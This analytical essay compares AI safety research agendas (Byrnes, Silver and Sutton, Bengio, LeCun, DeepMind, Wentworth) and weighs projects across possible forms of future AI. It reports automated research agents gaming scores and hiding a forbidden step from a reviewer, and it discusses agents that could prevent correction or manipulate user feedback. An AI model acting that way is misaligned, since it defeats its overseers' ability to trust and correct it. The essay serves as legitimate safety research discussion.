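A penalty for lying applies only when the lie is detected. Suppose an agent gains 2 points by lying and loses 10 if it is caught. Lying then raises its expected score whenever the chance of detection is below 20 per cent. Raising the penalty to 100 lowers that threshold to 2 per cent but doesn't remove the incentive. Byrnes (2025) argues in *Reward Function Design* that a capable agent trained this way will learn that breaking rules unnoticed is good, and will eventually apply that lesson to something much worse than lying. He calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends only on what the agent does and what happens in the world. Nearly all rewards in the reinforcement learning literature are behaviorist.

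People also get rewards from their thoughts. Byrnes's simplest example is a fear of spiders. The brain penalises the thought that a spider is nearby as well as the sight of one. If it penalised only the sight, people would learn to close their eyes. Similarly, it hurts to believe that a friend is suffering far away, and it is pleasant to imagine how an admired person would react to what one is doing. Byrnes calls these sympathy reward and approval reward. They would explain why most people wouldn't destroy a distant inhabited planet in exchange for a drink, even if nobody would ever find out.

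An AI version would have to read the agent's thoughts from its activations and reward or penalise them, which would make interpretability part of training. A penalty on activations might teach a network to represent its plans in a form the reward function can't detect, much as Google's accidental penalty taught a model to stop mentioning shortcuts. Byrnes defended this kind of training in a February 2026 post, but described the defence as "highly contingent" in the title.

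Byrnes thinks the human version might be dozens or hundreds of lines of code, which he hopes to work out from neuroscience. *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2025) describes two rough plans. The first is to give the AI particular desires directly, such as wanting to obey the law, though he worries that these won't last as the AI keeps learning and its concepts change. The second is to build in something like human social instincts, but those may produce decent behaviour only in beings that think at human speed and live among others of roughly equal power. He considers the problems with both plans severe and perhaps unsolvable.

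### The Era of Experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) takes a more optimistic view of a similar kind of AI. It argues that learning from human text is reaching its limits, because most of the useful data will soon be used up and no text contains discoveries that people haven't made. Its leading example is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that began with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more by trial and error.

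In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton expect future agents to learn continuously over months or years and to act directly on computers, instruments and robots. The agents would also reason in whatever way works best, which is unlikely to be human language, and would be rewarded for results. In RLHF, a person judges a cake recipe by reading it, so the system can't discover anything the judge fails to appreciate. These agents would instead be rewarded based on how the cake tastes to someone who bakes it.

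Silver and Sutton suggest that a second network could choose which measurements an agent is rewarded for and adjust them in response to the user's feedback. If a user asks to get fitter, the network might reward a mixture of resting heart rate, sleep and daily steps. If the user then complains of exhaustion, it would give steps less weight. Silver and Sutton think this would let people correct a bad goal gradually, long before an agent told to make paperclips used up the planet. They acknowledge that it can't guarantee perfect alignment, that long-running agents give people fewer chances to intervene, and that non-human reasoning may be harder to interpret.

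Byrnes replied in a 2025 post that their plan has an unsolved alignment problem. An agent rewarded for the user's heart rate and step count might score best by locking the user in a gym. The user's complaints are supposed to prevent this, but if the agent's higher goal is user satisfaction, it gains by controlling what the user reports. In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes gives the example of an AI that forces people to give good feedback by kidnapping their families.

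The main question is how long developers can keep correcting an agent. They already fix bad rewards by switching the agent off, changing the code and trying again. Byrnes agrees that this works while agents are weak, but expects it to fail once an agent can foresee the correction and prevent it. Silver and Sutton don't explain what would keep correction working then. They point out that drug trials and other physical experiments take time, which might slow AI's self-improvement. This delay would help less against an agent that needs only an internet connection.

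Investors are backing the idea. Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, whose first funding round was reportedly about $1 billion, according to *Era of Experience* (2026).

### Safeguards without human text

*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* distinguishes AI that does impressive things by copying what a skilled person would do from AI that does them by searching for actions that achieve its goals. Byrnes thinks LLMs mostly copy. Pre-training makes them write what people would write, so they pick up people's habits and manners along with their skills. By contrast, an RL agent that watches someone queue for ice cream learns only that queuing leads to ice cream, and doesn't come to want to queue or to object to pushing in.

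*Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025) illustrates how much of a model's ability comes from copying human text, using invented numbers for its chance of proving a difficult theorem. The chance is 10⁻⁵⁰ with random weights, 0.1 per cent after pre-training, and 30 per cent after all the later training. If each doubling of the chance counts as one bit, pre-training contributes about 156 bits, or 95 per cent of the total, and later training contributes about 8. But one bit is enough to determine whether a model uses the same skill honestly or dishonestly. A model could therefore get nearly all its ability from human text and still get its worst motives from RL.

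Several current safeguards would be weaker on an agent that learned mainly from experience.

| Safeguard | What helps it work on an LLM | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Pre-training already produces many decent answers to choose from | Reward has to create the behaviour, so its errors matter more |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | The model learned to reason in human language | The agent may find more efficient ways to think |
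| Testing before release | The weights then stay fixed | The agent keeps changing as it learns |
| Checks by a weaker AI | The checker can judge one answer at a time | A decision may depend on months of learning that the checker lacks |

RLHF's penalty for drifting from the original model also serves no purpose for an agent that starts from random weights, because it has no sensible original to stay close to.

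Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research replied to Byrnes that RLHF, interpretability and AI control (safeguards meant to work even if a model is hostile) should transfer quite directly. He also expects any new approach to grow out of LLMs and use them as components. The history of RLHF partly supports him, since researchers invented it for agents that began with random weights. But teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip is much easier than giving a general agent good motives. The encouraging interpretability comparison between Mamba and a transformer is also limited evidence, because both models were trained on the same human text. Silver and Sutton's agents would probably begin with human data too, so these safeguards would more likely weaken gradually than fail all at once.

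### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI in 2025 as an alternative to building ever more capable agents. It would explain and predict, but it would have no goals of its own in the world. One part would generate theories that might account for the data, and another would use them to answer questions. To estimate the chance of an event, the system would average over the theories:

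P(event | data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(event | theory).

It would also treat a written sentence as evidence that somebody wrote it, perhaps because it is true, or because the writer was mistaken or lying. An LLM's basic training only requires predicting the sentence.

Such a system could act as a guardrail for an agent by estimating the chance that each proposed action will cause serious harm. Suppose it blocks any action with more than a 1 per cent chance of harm. For one action, its most probable theory, with a probability of 90 per cent, gives a 0.1 per cent chance of harm, while a rival theory, with a probability of 10 per cent, gives a 30 per cent chance. The weighted average is about 3.1 per cent, so the guardrail blocks the action. A system that used only the most probable theory would have allowed it.

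In June 2025 Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop Scientist AI. At the end of 2026 the strongest public models were still LLMs that developers run as agents, and the Scientist AI research programme had not produced a comparable system.

The main objection is that anyone can turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would most probably achieve a goal and carrying out the answer. Gwern's commercial argument against tool AI applies here too. The objection has less force against the guardrail, which is meant to work alongside agents rather than replace them. But a guardrail has to predict the effects of an agent's plans quickly and cheaply enough that companies leave it switched on.

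### LeCun's built-in objectives

LeCun set out his architecture in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), when he was Meta's chief AI scientist. Unlike Bengio, he wants to build agents. A world model would predict the results of possible actions, using an abstract summary of the situation so that it needn't predict every pixel or word. A cost module would score the predicted results, and the system would search for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost. The designers would fix part of this module, the intrinsic cost, so that learning couldn't change it. It would play much the same role as Byrnes's steering part.

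Designers could write safety rules into the cost that the system minimises, which should make it easier to control than an LLM, whose behaviour depends on what it happened to learn. Suppose a kitchen robot can carry a knife straight past a child at a task cost of 1, or wait at a task cost of 3. If the designers add a cost of 10 for moving a blade near a person, the total is 11 for going ahead and 3 for waiting, so the robot waits. But if the world model fails to predict that the child will step forward, the extra cost never applies and the robot goes ahead. The designers also have to cover dangers that don't involve blades.

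Researchers have built parts of this design. In 2025 Meta released V-JEPA 2, a world model trained on more than a million hours of video. It could plan simple movements for a robot arm, such as picking up an object and moving it, after further training on about 62 hours of robot data. LeCun then left Meta and founded a company to pursue world models. V-JEPA 2 is progress on the learning part of the design, but moving objects with a robot arm is a weak test of whether built-in objectives would restrain a very capable planner.

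Byrnes objects that nobody knows what to write in the intrinsic cost. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he calls LeCun's proposal cursory and flawed, along with Silver and Sutton's, but credits all three for having one. He complains that most RL researchers don't. A 300-page textbook may devote a few paragraphs to what to reward and the rest to how to get more reward. Fixing the objectives in place would at least stop the system from changing them through learning, but it would also preserve any mistake the designers had made.

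### The case for staying with LLMs

Most safety researchers expect advanced AI to develop from LLMs, and recent progress supports that view. In December 2025 Byrnes admitted that LLMs hadn't yet levelled off and joked that they would any day, but a year later they still hadn't. In *Foom & Doom 1* he had used the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, as an example of a problem that might have a simple answer nobody had found. AI helped prove it in November 2026. The proof shows that AI is not confined to what people already know, though Byrnes's sealed box, in which AI would have to build a civilisation from nothing, remains untested.

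Developers may also add new mechanisms to LLMs one at a time. They have already added large amounts of RL and, reportedly, recurrent depth, and they could add continuous learning next. Safety researchers could then study each change on a system they mostly understand, and they might never need a separate theory of brain-like AI. Such a theory might also arrive too late, if LLMs become dangerous first or if LLM-based researchers can soon do the same work much faster.

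Byrnes answers that an LLM able to go far beyond human knowledge would have to imitate less and pursue results more, and would lose the imitation that made it fairly safe. A commenter objected that a model built on human imitation might keep human-like goals as it improved. The evidence so far is mixed. Later versions of o3 sided more with their grader, as Byrnes's argument would suggest, but LLM agents still rarely break rules when doing so would help them. Byrnes also expects that LLMs able to do his research would be equally able to invent the more dangerous kind of AI, and would not necessarily be any wiser about whether to build it.

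Part of his work doesn't depend on who is right. Another commenter pointed out that LLM developers also choose rewards without much theory, so research on what to reward should be useful to them. The studies of human social instincts are more closely tied to brain-like AI.

Byrnes defends those studies mainly on the grounds that so few people are preparing for this possibility. Suppose 1,000 researchers work on LLM safety and 10 on brain-like AI, and each doubling of either group improves its chance of success by the same amount. The value of one more researcher is then proportional to the probability of that form of AI divided by the size of the group. If brain-like AI has a 5 per cent chance of coming first, an extra researcher is about five times as useful there as in LLM safety, and if the chance is about 1 per cent, they are equally useful in either group.

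The calculation assumes progress is equally easy in both fields. If each doubling achieved only a tenth as much for brain-like AI, the extra researcher would do about twice as much good working on LLMs. Byrnes's experience suggests the difference could be large. He found neuroscience much easier than alignment because it has plenty of experimental data and questions that certainly have answers, while alignment for a machine that doesn't exist yet has neither.

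## Choosing research when the form is uncertain

Byrnes prepares for a form of AI that most of his colleagues consider unlikely, while Google DeepMind plans for the form it considers most likely. John Wentworth looks for ideas that would hold for any form of AI. Other researchers expect much of their work on LLMs to remain useful for whatever replaces LLMs.

### Google DeepMind's bet on continuity

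In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) list five assumptions behind Google DeepMind's safety plan. One is that the general way developers build AI today will remain the main route to more capable systems for the foreseeable future. They think very powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they mostly want safeguards that developers can quickly add to the systems they already train.

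Part of Shah and colleagues' evidence is that the paradigm still has room to grow. The computation used for the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to 2024, while mobile phone use only doubled each year at its fastest. They cite an analysis that found no technical barrier to a training run in 2030 with 10,000 times GPT-4's computation. Better algorithms also halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If both trends continue for five years, the largest training runs will use about 1,000 times as much computation, and each operation will achieve about 180 times as much.

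Shah and colleagues also argue that a new approach would have to compete with an industry that has already bought chips and trained engineers for the current one, and they knew of no alternative that came close. They give the counterargument that investors have more reason to look for something cheaper as training runs become more expensive.

LLMs have kept improving since then, as the plan assumed, but perhaps less through scale than it suggested. According to Kaplan's figures, most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which is only about five times the plan's figure for GPT-4.

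The plan defines the paradigm broadly, as scaling up computation and data, using them for learning and search, and inventing algorithms that use them more efficiently. This covers LLMs, but also AlphaGo, which learned to play Go partly by reinforcement learning and searched through possible moves. The assumption could therefore hold even if LLMs disappeared, and Byrnes's brain-like AGI would probably count as a continuation. Shah and colleagues' examples of a real break from the paradigm are human minds copied into computers and AI that hardly learns.

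This breadth makes the assumption more likely to be true, but less useful for predicting which methods will last. Many methods in the plan apply to any system that learns, and some, such as restricting access to files, apply to any program. Chain-of-thought monitoring requires much more of the system, and it could fail even if the paradigm continued.

The plan also postpones work on some hazards that could arise within the paradigm. For example, an AI system's goals might change as it reasons and forms new concepts during use. Shah and colleagues thought this might require a significant change of architecture, because current networks can do only limited sequential reasoning. Recurrent depth, which OpenAI reportedly used in Astra, is a small step towards removing that limit.

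If progress stalls, much of the plan will become irrelevant, along with much of the danger. Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's work on AGI safety and alignment, and his colleagues accept that many of their plans will no longer be appropriate if a new paradigm takes over. In *Rohin Shah on AGI Safety*, an interview Rob Wiblin recorded in December 2025, Shah said his team usually plans between three months and five years ahead. He also expected researchers to see problems coming.

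Planning this way works if the warning comes early enough to build the safeguard. That is more likely for a chain-of-thought monitor than for a safeguard that takes as long to build as Digital's security kernel did.

### Principles that outlast a paradigm

In the 2022 post that criticised Chris Olah's team for starting over, Wentworth also advised researchers to look for principles simple and general enough to still apply in the next paradigm. He took as his example a 1918 theorem by the mathematician Emmy Noether, which shows that every symmetry in the laws of physics implies a conserved quantity, one that never changes.

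For example, suppose the energy of two particles, V(x₁ − x₂), depends only on their separation. Moving both particles the same distance then changes nothing, which is a symmetry. The forces on them are

F₁ = −V′(x₁ − x₂) and F₂ = +V′(x₁ − x₂).

These cancel, so the particles' total momentum stays the same. Noether proved her theorem for classical physics. The connection between symmetry and conservation also holds in quantum mechanics, although her proof does not carry over.

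Wentworth hopes that some of his results will last in the same way. One is that information passed along a sufficiently long chain is either lost completely or preserved almost perfectly. If each link miscopies a yes-or-no message 1 per cent of the time, the message is right 57 per cent of the time after 100 links and no better than a coin toss after 500. Information gets through only if the links copy it almost perfectly. Wentworth expects some version of this result to hold even if researchers change their definitions of information and distance.

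He advised against jumping straight to the next paradigm, because old principles help narrow the search for new ones. Einstein, for example, built special relativity on equations that physicists had already worked out for electricity and magnetism.

The difficulty is knowing in advance which principles will last. Wentworth recommended trusting one's instincts, and thought the main signs were simplicity and generality. But classical physics also had a simple, general rule for adding speeds. If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second on a train moving at 30, the passenger moves at 31 relative to the ground. Special relativity replaced this rule with

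w = (u + v) / (1 + uv/c²),

where c is the speed of light. Two speeds of half the speed of light therefore combine to 0.8c instead of c. The old rule had looked at least as safe as Noether's theorem does.

Wentworth also suggested a minimum standard that researchers can check: a tool or principle should work on at least two existing kinds of network. This seems more useful than instinct. Sparse autoencoders meet it, since they work on transformers, Mamba and diffusion models, though all of these process text.

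Critics of Wentworth's approach point out that fields often advance through small improvements that work well together. Better training data, for instance, usually helps whatever the architecture, and even a new design like Mamba can keep many older components. Defenders reply that a field can advance this way only after someone has solved its central problem, which nobody has done for alignment. The two sides also disagree about whether a change that invalidates much of today's safety research will come before AI systems can take over the research.

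### Reusing work on language models

Some alignment researchers accept that the first AI capable of taking over may not be an LLM, but argue that research on LLMs would still reduce the risk. Some of that research would transfer directly. A test that looks only at behaviour, such as whether a system can carry out a cyberattack, doesn't depend on how the system works inside. The software that runs such tests and searches the records for problems should also need little change.

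An experimental design can be reused on a new form of AI even if the original results don't apply to it. For example, researchers have trained an LLM to have a hidden goal and then asked teams to discover it. They could repeat this with any system they can train to do specific things, and they would already know what to ask and how to set up the experiment.

Safety research on LLMs could also help indirectly, because LLMs will probably help to build and supervise their successors. A trustworthy LLM could check a new system's actions, whereas a misaligned one might sabotage the new system's training or pass on its own goals. A trustworthy LLM could help even if the new system is unlike it, but it would have to do careful work where people can't easily check the results. An LLM with no hidden goals may still do that work badly. Better-aligned LLMs may also help developers build a dangerous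 successor sooner.

The main weakness of direct transfer is that a test may run on a new system but no longer measure the same thing. Suppose one system in five is deceptive, and a test catches 90 per cent of deceptive LLMs while wrongly flagging 10 per cent of honest ones. An LLM that passes then has a 2.7 per cent chance of being deceptive. If the test catches only half of the deceptive systems of a new kind, a system of that kind that passes has a 12 per cent chance of being deceptive. A developer who relied on the old accuracy figures would underestimate the risk more than fourfold.

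Researchers would therefore have to check the test again, perhaps by training some of the new systems to deceive. Even then, deception that people train into a system may look different from deception that develops by itself.

### Predicting or influencing the form

*My research agenda and work* describes a middle course between studying current models and studying ideal agents. Researchers would predict what the first AI capable of taking over will be like, in enough detail to see how its alignment might fail. The author, who worked for 23 years in a lab that modelled the brain, puts the chance that this AI will be an enhanced LLM at 50 to 90 per cent. The enhancements would include lasting memory, better planning and the ability to notice its own mistakes. Safety researchers can study these before developers have perfected them. One proposal is to have a separate copy of the model review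 each action before it affects the world or enters the agent's memory.

The author's record shows how hard such predictions are. In 2023, the author expected developers to add these abilities by surrounding LLMs with software for memory and planning. Early systems of this kind, such as AutoGPT, did not quickly become useful. The author now calls the prediction largely wrong about speed and order, but was right that step-by-step reasoning would be important.

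Another option is to influence which form arrives first. *When capabilities work is the safe bet* argues that someone who believes LLMs are unusually easy to align may do more good by making them more capable than by making them safer. If p is the probability that the first superintelligence is an LLM, the total risk of catastrophe is

p × (risk with an LLM) + (1 − p) × (risk with something else).

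Suppose p is 70 per cent and the risk is 20 per cent with LLMs and 60 per cent without them, so the total risk is 32 per cent. Safety work that reduces the LLM risk by a tenth, to 18 per cent, lowers the total by 1.4 percentage points, while capability work that raises p by a tenth, to 77 per cent, lowers it by 2.8.

The comparison depends on both changes being equally easy. *When capabilities work is the safe bet* acknowledges that its assumption of equal 10 per cent changes is arbitrary, and that so many people are already trying to make LLMs succeed that another person may make little difference. The formula also ignores time. Faster progress on LLMs leaves less time to make them safe, and more capable LLMs might help somebody invent the other form.

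### A worked example

A researcher can compare projects by multiplying the probability of each form of AI by the share of the project's value that would transfer to it. Suppose one project improves chain-of-thought monitors and another improves the permissions that limit what an agent can do. If advanced AI reasons in words, the monitoring project is worth 10 units and the permissions project 7.

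| Form of advanced AI | Probability | Transfer of monitoring | Transfer of permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM agents that reason in words | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| LLM agents that reason mostly in internal numbers | 20% | 10% | 90% |
| Agents that learn mainly from experience | 10% | 0% | 50% |

The expected values are

monitoring: 10 × (0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0) = 7.2

permissions: 7 × (0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 6.5.

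Monitoring is the better project. But if the first form's probability falls to 50 per cent and the second's rises to 40, monitoring is worth 5.4 and permissions 6.4. The two projects are worth the same when the first form's probability is about 62 per cent. Someone whose estimate ranged from 50 to 90 per cent couldn't tell which project was better.

The example also treats all three forms as equally dangerous. If agents that learn from experience would do five times as much harm as the others, protection against them would be worth five times as much. Permissions would then score 7.9 even with the original probabilities, while monitoring would stay at 7.2.

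All these numbers are invented, but researchers can improve some more than others. They can estimate how well a method transfers by trying it on existing alternatives, as Paulo and colleagues did with RNNs, but the probabilities are harder to test.

### How long will the current approach last?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander estimates when another advance as important as LLMs will come. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. LLMs and the transformer are about nine years old, so he expects the next comparable advance in about nine years. He also gives a 25 per cent chance that it will come within three years.

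The three-year figure follows from assuming that we are looking at the current period at a random moment. There is then a 25 per cent chance that we are in its last quarter. When that quarter begins, three quarters of the period have passed, so the time remaining is one third of the age so far. More generally, if an approach is a years old, the chance that no comparable advance comes within r years is

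a / (a + r).

Alexander applies the rule to LLMs and deep learning. Applying it to other landmark discoveries on his list, earlier or later, gives very different answers.

| Landmark | Age in 2026 | 25% chance of a comparable advance within | Chance of none by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought (2024) | 2 years | 8 months | 33% |
| Transformers and LLMs (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 69% |
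| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5.3 years | 80% |
| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 59 years | 20 years | 94% |

Which row of the table applies depends on what a safety method needs. A method that works on any deep network is much more likely to last than one that needs a model to write out its reasoning. The table probably overstates how soon methods will fail, though, because a new advance doesn't always replace the old one. For example, developers added chain of thought to LLMs, and the transformer is a kind of deep learning.

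Alexander thinks the next advance could come sooner than the rule suggests, because the number of AI researchers is growing quickly and AI will increasingly help them. A new approach might also spread faster. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the computing power to train a large version of a promising design right away. But he argues that the leading companies won't risk a new approach while LLMs keep improving. If he is right on both points, safety researchers may see no change for years and then have very little time to adapt.

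Wentworth made a bolder forecast in 2022, that the next paradigm was less than five years away. Those five years are nearly over and nothing has replaced the transformer or pre-training on text, so he was wrong about architecture. But he also predicted major qualitative changes even if LLMs remained the main route, and he counted the move from image classifiers to image generators as one of the recent shifts. He was right by that looser standard, because developers have since turned chatbots into reasoning models and then into agents that work for a day or more.

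He warned that work closely tied to the current paradigm would probably have to be thrown out, but that has mostly not happened. Researchers still use RLHF and study transformer circuits, although they had to develop new methods for written reasoning and long tasks.

### Automated alignment research

Betting on the current form of AI is less risky if researchers can quickly adapt their methods when the form changes. AI systems may make this much easier. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave teams of five AI agents ten measurable problems, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). Each agent searched the literature, wrote a training method and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes. After seeing the scores, it tried again, and it could repeat this for up to 48 hours.

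For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

If a model improved from 60 to 80 per cent, the method had closed half the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. The geometric mean multiplies the shares together and then takes a root, so a method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and nothing on a third would score zero, even though its ordinary average would be 60 per cent. The agents therefore had to improve results on every benchmark.

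For all ten problems, the agents' best method also improved the model's behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues tested further still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. On the seven problems for which experienced safety researchers had proposed ideas, the best agent method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the 28 safety researchers had up to eight hours each and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

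The cost difference is easier to interpret. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run and a researcher $150. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960, not counting the chips that train the models, while one researcher working for eight hours costs $1,200.

If projects were easy to adapt when the form of AI changes, the methods that transfer worst would gain the most. Suppose automated researchers could recover half of the value a project loses to such a change. In the version of the worked example where AI that reasons in words has only a 50 per cent chance, monitoring would rise from 5.4 to 7.7 and permissions from 6.4 to 6.7, making monitoring the better project again.

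But the agents depended on benchmarks that people had already built and checked. A new form of AI may fail in ways that no existing benchmark measures, and METR's results suggest that AI models can't yet design good new ones. Automated researchers also need access to the new system while it is still safe to experiment on. If Byrnes is right that getting from the first impressive brain-like AI to superintelligence will take little further research, even a 48-hour search could start too late.

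Chen and colleagues also detected cheating by the agents in 2.4 per cent of 1,601 runs, and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, and others hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer. Such cheating would be harder to catch in research without a clear score.

### Can AI judge what is worth studying?

Researchers also have to decide which problems matter, and AI does much better at some parts of this than others. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested whether models can choose good experiments once given a problem. The model described each experiment to a second AI, which wrote the code, ran it and reported the results. A model that matched an expert's final score in 20 hours of computing time, when the expert had needed 40, counted as twice as efficient.

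The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, attempted seven of the eight tasks and refused the eighth. On average it was 2.3 times as efficient as each task's best expert, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The tasks were easy to score and gave quick feedback. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately left out the choice of problem.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer to testing that choice. Experienced safety researchers scored research proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then scored the proposals again. The study kept 92 pairs of proposals where the researchers were confident and the scores differed clearly. The best model, Fable 5, picked the proposal the researchers had scored higher 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for another researcher. With 92 pairs, a model that guessed at random would reach 60 per cent or more about one time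 in thirty. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) gave AI agents a field's literature up to the end of 2025 and measured how closely their proposals, more than 90,000 in all, matched the papers the field published in 2026. The agents were better at finding the directions that researchers pursued than at turning them into concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to those whose ideas appeared in no human paper. This is some evidence against the idea that AI can already find good projects that people have overlooked.

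Critics of Wentworth's advice think that people may be able to hand research over to AI before the paradigm changes. The reply is that AI may produce alignment work that looks good but won't hold for later systems, and that people who understand only the current paradigm won't notice. The results so far suggest that models are ready to improve a method that people have chosen, but not to decide alone which methods to pursue.

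Neither *TASTE* nor *IdeaTaste* can show whether a model would recognise that a whole field is betting on the wrong form of AI. Both use human researchers' choices as the standard, so a model that matched them perfectly would make the same bet. A better test might show a model only the safety research published before 2020 and ask which projects would still be useful once LLMs arrived. The model's training text would also have to stop at 2020, or it would already know the answer.
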